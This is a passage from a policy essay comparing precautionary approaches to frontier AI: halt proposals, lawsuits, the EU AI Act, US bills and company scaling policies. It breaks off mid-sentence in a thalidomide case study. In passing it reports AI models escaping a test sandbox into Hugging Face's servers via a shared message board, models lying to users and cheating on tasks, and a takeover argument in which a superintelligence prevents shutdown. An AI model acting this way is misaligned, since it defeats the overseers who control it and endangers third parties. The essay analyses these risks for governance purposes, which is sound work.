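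This is a good argument against expecting a checklist to make language models safe, but it is weaker against the precautionary principle, which people devised for cases where the usual estimates aren't available. It does count against Gardiner's version, because nobody can apply maximin without some idea of the worst outcome. A company also doesn't need a complete list of dangers to test for the ones it already suspects, such as help with making a pathogen.

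Howell would regulate particular uses of AI, much as Kapoor and Narayanan would. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, before they had been put to any use that a regulator could supervise.

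## The case for holding back until safety is shown

A regulator could have acted before those models had users only if it had a say in whether OpenAI could train them. Some people want governments to have that power over the most capable systems. They think an assessment is worth little unless the regulator can refuse permission. They also think a company should have to show that its system is safe, which is the strong form of precaution applied to a single technology.

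### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

The most uncompromising version of this case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to align AI. Their argument has five steps.

1. Developers grow an AI instead of writing it. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read the system's goals in those numbers or write a goal into them.
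2. Training a system to succeed at long tasks makes it pursue goals, but not quite the ones its developers had in mind. Evolution gave people a taste for energy-rich food, and they went on to invent sweeteners with no calories.
3. A superintelligence with almost any goal could use the resources people live on. It would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off or building a rival.
4. It would win the conflict, even though nobody can say in advance how, much as a chess program beats a player who can't predict its moves.
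5. Developers get one attempt. They can practise only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and their methods then have to work on the first system that is strong enough.

They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone will die.

Few researchers dispute the first step. To support the second, Scher and colleagues, who work at the same institute, cite models that lie to users and cheat on tasks despite their developers' best efforts. But the same models do what people ask most of the time, and the argument holds only if the remaining failures would be deadly in a far more capable system. The fifth step rules out learning by trial and error.

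Amodei distrusts this way of reasoning. He wrote that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" turn out to be wrong. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who quotes this passage in *Full speed ahead!*, replied that Amodei should give readers his concrete reasons for expecting these predictions to fail in humanity's favour. Unpredictability is also an awkward defence for a developer, because a company can't promise that its system will be safe if it can't predict what the system will do.

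Someone can reject the near-certainty of extinction in the book's title and still want a halt. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict measures against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. But a country can make its reactors safer without giving up electricity for decades, so the comparison leaves out the benefits of AI that people would forgo during a halt.

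### What the calls for a halt ask for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called for much less, a six-month pause, and Yudkowsky refused to sign it because he thought that was far too short. In October 2025 the institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues describes how governments could carry out such a prohibition.

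| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | Training of systems stronger than GPT-4 | At least six months | Shared safety rules, overseen by outside experts, that make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" |
| October 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | No fixed term | Broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support |
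| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | As long as necessary, potentially decades | A years-long record of solving alignment problems, expert consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse |

The letter set both a length and a condition for the pause, and it wasn't clear what should happen if six months passed before the rules were ready. No laboratory paused, so the question never arose. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced xAI four months later.

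The agreement is the only one of the three with numbers. It would prohibit any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and inspectors would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The 10^24 limit is low enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in early 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The agreement exempts specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

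Yudkowsky and Soares want similar controls, and say governments should destroy a rogue data centre if nothing else stops it. They give no date for lifting the ban. Their conclusion covers only current techniques and understanding of AI, so in principle a much better science of AI would remove the reason for the ban.

All these proposals would stop training, whereas a company usually assesses a model after training and before release. Scher and colleagues explain that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another. They also doubt that anyone can predict at what scale a dangerous ability will appear, so they would rather stop too early. But testers can't examine an untrained model, so the decision has to rest on what people know about the method and earlier, weaker systems.

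### Consent

Häggström objects to building superintelligence without the consent of the people it would put at risk, whatever the exact size of that risk. He was answering Nick Bostrom, who had calculated that people alive today might gain on average from an early launch even if the danger were high. Bostrom compared the launch to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Surgeons ask the patient first, and Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent".

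Häggström admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a blanket prohibition, so he asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also thinks the expected gain doesn't capture what people want, because many care about future generations. He expects that an average person would refuse a life of 1,000 years if it came with even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030. This is a guess about public opinion that a survey could test.

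A majority vote doesn't fully solve Häggström's problem of consent, because people who vote against superintelligence would still be exposed to the risk. Similarly, a surgeon may not operate on a patient just because the rest of the ward voted for it. But people with incurable diseases haven't consented to a delay either. Häggström could answer that a delay leaves them with the risks they already had, while a launch imposes a new one on everyone.

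Consent is a separate condition from safety. An informed majority might accept a 5% risk, or might reject living alongside a superintelligence even if every expert considered it safe. The October statement requires both safety and consent. Under the draft agreement, a council that at first consists of the United States and China could change the terms. Even if everyone in those two countries agreed to lift the halt, they would make up only about a fifth of humanity.

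### The Sanders and Casar bill

The demand for a halt reached Congress on 3 September 2026, when Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI released Astra the same day, and that the company's president said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as a person). Sanders argued that the companies had already promised to stop in such circumstances. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes OpenAI's pledge to "halt further development" of systems it could not make safe, and similar pledges by Meta and Anthropic.

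The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on other advanced systems. According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), the pause would cover systems trained on at least 10^25 operations, ten times the limit in the draft agreement. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then submit their plans before development and need final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

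Neither the bill's permanent ban nor its pause quite amounts to holding back until safety is shown. The ban would stay in place whatever the evidence of safety, unless Congress changed the law. The pause ends with an administrative event, so a president could shorten it by staffing the department quickly and writing weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

The definitions are a problem too. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which arguably described models already on sale. The text introduced on 23 September covers systems that outperform people at most tasks or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. But it also bans systems with "precursor" traits, including the capacity to deceive people, which existing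 models have shown in tests.

Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in Congress, which Republicans then controlled. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

### The lawsuits

Seven weeks later, on 12 November, the same group joined the consumer organisation Public Citizen and two other nonprofits in suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the groups want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new models. They rely on a California law against unfair business practices, and say the companies endanger public health and interfere with property such as computer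 systems. As evidence of the danger, they cite the companies' leaders, including Amodei, who in 2025 put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four.

The complaint uses both past break-ins and a forecast of extinction, and a judge will probably find the break-ins easier to deal with. The headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks. Courts can lift an injunction when the facts change, so if the plaintiffs won, the companies could presumably return with evidence that a new model was safe.

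Some state governments have made narrower demands. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes suits that eight states filed against OpenAI in October. The suits would bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values, which explicitly puts the burden of proof on the developer. Florida had asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI responded that it had paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

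Companies that slow down together also risk a lawsuit. On 18 September, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies that make them, claiming that the executives' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement that gives customers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). A halt imposed by law would largely avoid this risk, because each company would be obeying the government rather than a deal with its rivals.

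### Whether rivals would continue

The most common objection to a halt is that it would only give the lead to whoever ignores it. Supporters of a halt largely agree that this would happen if one country stopped alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. This counts against the Sanders and Casar bill, which would halt American companies immediately and only then seek agreements abroad.

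A small model shows why the danger alone doesn't determine whether countries race or halt. Suppose two countries can each race to build superintelligence or halt, and the first superintelligence kills everyone with probability *q*. If it doesn't, the country that built it gains *W* and the other loses *K*. If it does, each country loses *D*.

If the rival halts, racing is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* and halting is worth zero, so halting is better when *qD* > (1 − *q*)*W*. If *D* is 20 times *W*, halting is better when *q* is above about 5%. But if the rival races, a country with an even chance of winning does better by racing too, provided a second racer doesn't make catastrophe more likely. Its advantage over halting is (1 − *q*)(*W* + *K*)/2, which is positive whenever *q* is below 100%.

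Two governments that both take the danger seriously would therefore want to halt together, but neither would halt alone, so they need a way to trust each other. A government that thinks the danger is close to zero prefers to race whatever the other does.

Neither government sounded ready to negotiate a mutual limit in September. Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins, treating the danger as small. In Beijing, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the Americans calling for a slowdown of "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition", TechRadar reported. Amodei's essay had called a Chinese lead a grave danger to the world, so Guo had some reason to hear it as a plan to stay ahead. He objected to confrontation without rejecting a mutual limit, but he didn't offer to negotiate one. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't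 exist, and expect it to appear if leaders come to understand the risk.

### Checking a halt and ending it

Inspectors could look for chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones from a few suppliers. Under the draft agreement, governments would find existing chips, track new ones, and prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations.

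Better algorithms would undermine a limit on computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would fit under the 10^24 limit in just over four years. They therefore propose restricting research as well, though they call this "normally a bad idea". They think it is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills, and inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But an idea is much easier to hide than a data centre, and one idea, the transformer design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut computing needs about sevenfold.

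Critics also worry that a body with the power to track chips and question scientists would become oppressive. Scher and colleagues accept that someone could abuse these powers, but think the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

Ending a halt safely may be harder than starting one. The chips would still exist, so a country that left the agreement could start a large training run quickly. Leaders who suspected a secret project elsewhere might abandon the agreement and race to build a superintelligence first. The planned way to end the halt is a single development project under global monitoring, and governments would have to agree on who runs it.

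### What would count as showing safety

Some critics say that no test could satisfy people who fear extinction, so "until safety is shown" means never. They are close to right about tests of behaviour alone. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, a statistician can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the chance of disaster is under one in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 trials without a failure, all resembling the real situation. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their fifth step that no trial on a weaker system resembles the real situation.

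Engineers in other fields don't rely on such trials. American nuclear regulators aim for less than a one-in-10,000 chance per year that a reactor's core will be damaged. Engineers know how a reactor works, so they can calculate that chance from the failure rates of pumps and valves instead of running thousands of reactors until they fail. People who want a halt similarly want to understand how an AI's goals form well enough to predict its behaviour, and then to see those predictions come true for years.

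The conditions in the draft agreement are of this kind, but they are vague. The agreement doesn't specify the number of years or which problems researchers must solve, and someone would have to decide whose opinion counts towards a consensus. Yudkowsky could refuse to agree for decades, while a panel chosen by the companies might agree in a month. The drafters leave these details open to debate. If governments settled them before the halt began, as a company should fix a capability threshold before testing, developers would at least know what they had to prove.

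## How laws and company policies put precaution into practice for AI

Governments have already written AI rules that stop well short of a halt. For each rule, they had to decide what triggers action, what standard of evidence applies, who bears the burden of proof, and whether anyone can block a release.

### The European Commission's guidelines of 2000

In its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), the European Commission explained how it would use the principle in areas such as food safety and the environment. It wanted to protect people from poorly understood dangers and to stop governments using precaution as "a disguised form of protectionism".

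Officials may invoke the principle when a potentially dangerous effect has been identified but scientists can't determine the risk with enough certainty. They must first conduct as complete a scientific evaluation as possible, and it must show "reasonable grounds for concern". The Commission also told them not to confuse precaution with the caution scientists apply to their own data, which partly addresses Manson's worry about counting the same fear twice.

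The response must then be proportionate to the level of protection the government has chosen. It can be anything from a research project to a ban, and sometimes it is right to do nothing. Officials compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, and health takes precedence over economic considerations. That ranking helps when a factory's profits conflict with its neighbours' health, but much less in the cases Sunstein raised, where health is at stake on both sides.

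A precautionary measure has no fixed end date. It lasts while the evidence is incomplete and the risk is still too high for society to accept, and officials must review it as the science changes. Someone must also be responsible for producing the missing evidence. In the Sanders and Casar bill, by contrast, the end of the pause does not depend on new evidence.

According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary, the Commission's approach normally places the burden of proof on consumers, who have to show that a product on the market is dangerous. Medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions. For other products, officials may require the producer to prove that a product is not dangerous, but only case by case.

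### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act puts more of the work on the developer. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The amount of computation is a crude trigger because it doesn't measure what a model can do, but a company knows the figure before training ends, when there is no finished model to test.

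The Act doesn't require companies to get permission before releasing a model, but the Commission can evaluate the model afterwards. If it finds a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can require changes, restrict sales or order a recall, though a recall can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a company up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

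The summer's break-ins led to its first test. In October the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the companies had volunteered documents, which the office found insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

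Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these escapes, as Euronews reports in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The models broke out during tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market.

The Commission could reply in at least three ways. It could argue that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and that the incidents involved Hugging Face's actual servers. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial to gather data, and OpenAI never meant its models to leave the sandbox. A better argument is that the duty to assess systemic risk explicitly includes risks that come from developing a model. Stanciuc reports that officials may treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could also argue that only one of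 the OpenAI models involved was still in internal testing, so the exemption might not protect the others.

If the companies win, the EU law will require them to look for dangers but won't cover the stage at which this summer's dangers appeared.

### State laws that require disclosure

American states have required less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its main duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days,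 or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers.

The company chooses its own thresholds, and California cannot block a release. But once the company has published a framework, the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. For comparison, Anthropic was reportedly approaching a valuation of $2 trillion in September. The fine itself will hardly affect launch dates, though a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules might.

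The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to remove the prohibition and bring the act close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

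CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among states and other governments that companies should write, follow and publish safety frameworks. Legislators can agree on this approach partly because it doesn't require them to decide how dangerous a model has to be before someone stops it.

### Testing by agreement in Washington

On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order on AI. He had called off a signing ceremony in May because, he told reporters, he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) described the final version as narrower.

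Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. In a form of staged release, a developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose them. These partners could include the people who defend rural hospitals and local utilities.

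All of it is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at explaining how to grow a virus would not meet the threshold. Because the threshold is secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials have moved it to suit a company or to punish one. Officials finalised the details of the testing programme in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that they were still unpublished on 10 September.

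At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House, promising independent audits and stronger internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the approach as self-regulatory. The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), and control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The companies will be paying the auditors who inspect them, which is the weakness Karpf saw in embedded evaluators.

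The system seems less voluntary in practice. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), an automated summary of news reports, describes an October rule that requires companies to report and fix security incidents, with no stated penalties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, companies are waiting for the government's agreement, but no statute specifies the evidence they need or lets them appeal.

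### Three bills in Congress

The bill Hashim and colleagues had in mind is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of three serious proposals on frontier AI before Congress in early December. None of them is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

MONITOR would create a full licensing system, in which a developer must get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing. This comes closest to how regulators treat medicines, and it clearly puts the burden of proof on the developer.

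The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent verifiers, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. It began in July as a bipartisan bill sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte, which would have required audits, incident reports and other duties that grew with the developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that uniform national standards were meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

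Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have written the strongest of the three, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before they are deployed internally or externally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve, which would turn Amodei's pacing into law.

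Internal deployment matters because the Hugging Face break-in happened before one of the models had any outside users. Requiring a licence for release would not have prevented it. Even the SAFE draft might not have, since it requires testing and the models escaped during a test. Evaluators inside the company would at least have had a chance to notice the shared message board in the months before the break-in.

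SAFE is the only one of the three with support from both parties, since Maloy is a Republican. But apart from emergency orders to halt, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the bill passed in January 2027, it would take full effect in the middle of 2028.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. This is a big change from June, when a draft called the Great American AI Act would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought its treatment of state laws made it harmful overall.

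### Amodei's aviation model

Some of this resembles what Amodei had asked for in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argued that the government should treat frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft, which need technical tests before they can carry passengers.

His company had until then asked only for transparency. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. Under Anthropic's own safety policy, he had seen that requirements that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of the compliance effort, and Congress can't revise a law as easily as a company can revise its policy. He changed his mind after Anthropic's Mythos Preview model showed in April how good AI had become at hacking.

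Under his plan, a qualified third party would test any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private firm inspected by the government. The government could block or reverse a release only because of those four dangers, and there would be safeguards against political favouritism.

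Amodei leaves the burden of proof unclear. He writes that a release should be blocked if the model does not meet high safety standards, but elsewhere that the government may block a model that someone has determined to be an unacceptable risk. If the tests are inconclusive, the model would be blocked under the first rule but released under the second. Inconclusive results may well be the norm for the systems that worry people most.

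The comparison with aircraft is also limited, because engineers can calculate how a wing or a reactor will fail, but nobody can yet do this for an AI model. Amodei accepts that future systems may be more like nuclear materials than aeroplanes and may need stricter rules.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said the plan went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its own dominance. Six months later, three bills included the power to block dangerous AI.

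The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews another plan for a checkpoint before release, points out that such a checkpoint can only be as effective as the agency that runs it, in this case the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It suggests that because there are only about five frontier companies to examine, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

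### Company policies

Until a bill passes, developers in the United States mostly decide for themselves whether to hold back a model. The large companies use capability thresholds to decide. These thresholds are precautionary because a company acts when a model becomes able to do serious harm, without waiting for the harm to happen.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while developing it. The company's leaders make the decisions, with advice from an internal safety group. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

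Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, adds an earlier alert level that triggers a warning before a model reaches a critical one. The gap allows for tests that underestimate a model's capabilities and for progress between tests. Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, staff must make a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable.

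Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, was the first of the three. In May 2025, the company applied it by releasing Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against biological weapons, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not established that it had. That standard places the burden of proof on those who want fewer safeguards, even though both sides worked for the same company.

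California's law can make a company follow a policy like these, but the company can still change the policy. A large developer only has to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, so a threshold that applies during one test could be removed before the next.

| Framework | What triggers action | Evidence needed | Who bears the burden of proof | Can anyone block release? |
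|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2000 | A potentially dangerous effect and an uncertain risk | Reasonable grounds for concern, after a scientific evaluation | Usually those who allege danger; the producer in some cases | Yes, if a ban is proportionate |
| EU AI Act | Training above 10^25 operations | None for the basic duties; a serious and substantiated concern to restrict a model | The developer must assess risks; the Commission must justify a restriction | Not by refusing approval; the Commission can restrict or recall |
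| SB 53 (California) | Training above 10^26 operations, with most duties for large companies | None to require disclosure | The state must show a violation | No |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Much as in California | None to require disclosure | The state must show a violation | No |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Cyber ability above a classified level | The government's own test | Nobody formally; testing is voluntary | Not under the order |
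| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | An advanced model from a large developer | Independent verification, with no binding federal standards | Largely the government, if it wants to block | Yes |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Planned release of an advanced model | Independent verification that satisfies the regulator | The developer | Yes, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Planned internal or external deployment | Government tests against government standards | The developer must meet the standards | Yes, including internal use |
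| Amodei's proposal | Training above a set amount of computation | Third-party tests for four dangers | Unclear when tests are inconclusive | Yes, for those four dangers |
| OpenAI's policy | "High" or "Critical" capability | The company's tests and judgement | Staff who want to deploy | Only the company |
| Google DeepMind's policy | A critical capability level, with an earlier alert | The company's tests and a written safety case | Staff who want to deploy | Only the company |
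| Anthropic's policy | A capability threshold, observed or in some cases expected | The company's tests and forecasts | Staff who want fewer safeguards | Only the company |

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that greatly speeds up AI progress. The company counts it as met if it either observes or expects the speed-up. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. It cited "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than anything it had observed in current models.

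A trigger based on expectation makes sense when a safeguard takes a long time to build. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous ability doubles every four months and the safeguard takes eight months to build. If a company waits until it observes the threshold, its models will reach four times that level before the safeguard is ready. To be ready on time, it has to start when the ability is at a quarter of the threshold, relying only on a forecast. If progress then slows to a doubling every eight months, the safeguard will be ready eight months early. Spending the money too soon is usually a much smaller mistake than finishing the safeguard too late.

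But a company can skew a forecast more easily than a test score. If it wants to launch, it can predict slower progress, and outsiders would struggle to prove the forecast dishonest. Before Anthropic's declaration, METR had thought it plausible that the July models were already over the company's early-warning line. Five days before the filing, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. So there was some observed evidence of a speed-up, but Anthropic did not rely on it.

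The company also had a legal reason to be frank, because investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that reason, METR's estimate or the forecast itself mattered most.

Meeting the threshold also does not stop Anthropic from building the next model. The company had already dropped its pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. An early threshold is useful only if meeting it leads to substantial action, and Anthropic decides both when the threshold is met and what it must then do.

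### Liability after the fact

Courts, by contrast, usually act after something has gone wrong. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards and that the company endangered the public.

The trigger is an actual event, so the state doesn't have to predict which models will be dangerous. It must still prove its case, normally by showing that its account is more likely than not to be true. A judge can also consider what a company did during an internal test, a stage that the EU's exemption may exclude from its rules.

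Foreseeability matters because courts judge negligence by whether a company took reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for this in a 1947 case about a drifting barge. A person is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. If better isolation of a test would have cost $10 million and removed a 5% chance of $1 billion in damage, skipping it was careless, because the expected loss was $50 million. An upfront risk assessment relies on a similar calculation, but a court does it already knowing that the accident happened. Each incident also makes the next one more foreseeable, so OpenAI's rivals will find it harder to say they could not have known.

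Negligence law works less well for dangers that nobody foresaw, because a company can take reasonable care and still do great harm. The SAFE draft would instead make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Developers who expect to pay for unforeseen harm have a reason to look for dangers in advance. In the plan that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed, liability for severe harm was meant to give the other duties consequences, but nobody had turned that principle into a workable standard.

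Neither kind of liability can do much about a disaster too large for the developer to pay for. The Hugging Face case is far easier for a court, since the victim survived and investigators could reconstruct the attack. But the damage was small, so if a court based the award only on the harm, OpenAI could lose and still pay very little for a company its size.

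## What happened when earlier technologies were assessed first

Most of the new AI rules are too recent for us to know whether they prevent more harm than they cause, but older technologies have records that go back decades. To learn from those records, we need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened if people had been more or less careful. Many arguments about the records are about how someone made that estimate.

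### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

West German pharmacies began selling thalidomide, a sleeping pill, in 1957, and pregnant women also took it for nausea. It caused severe birth defects, such as missing or shortened limbs, in about 10,000 babies worldwide, roughly half of them in West Germany. In September 1960, a company applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence of safety until late 1961, when doctors abroad linked the drug to the birth defects. The United States counted 17 affected births, compared with the more than 15,000 it would have had at West Germany's rate per head.

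The United States kept the sleeping pill off the market while another rich country allowed it to be sold in the same years, which makes this an unusually good comparison. Americans lost very little by waiting because they had other sleeping pills.

Some American women got thalidomide from their doctors because the company had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors as part of what it called testing. The law hardly regulated drug trials until 1962, when Congress required companies to notify the FDA before testing a drug on people and to get patients' consent. Lawyers now see a similar gap in the EU's AI Act, which exempts testing done before a model goes on sale.

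The 1962 law also required companies to prove that a drug worked. Kelsey hadn't needed that rule, since the FDA could already refuse a drug that wasn't shown to be safe. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated what the new requirement cost consumers. Companies introduced about 40 new medicines a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. He used the earlier relationship between drug sales and new drugs to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and found no other reason for such a fall. After subtracting the money patients no longer wasted on useless drugs, he concluded that the law hurt consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on medicines.

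Peltzman's method attributes to the law the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tested for other causes in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Much of the American decline therefore had some other cause, perhaps that chemists had already found the easier drugs. The law still seems to have roughly doubled the cost of a new drug.

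Some of the missing drugs would also have been ineffective. When the FDA applied the new standard to about 3,400 products it had approved before 1962, it judged more than 1,000 ineffective.

How strict the standard should be depends on the disease. Regulators usually accept a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass its trial by luck. A stricter limit lets fewer useless drugs through but rejects more that work. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, looked for the limit that minimises the total expected harm:

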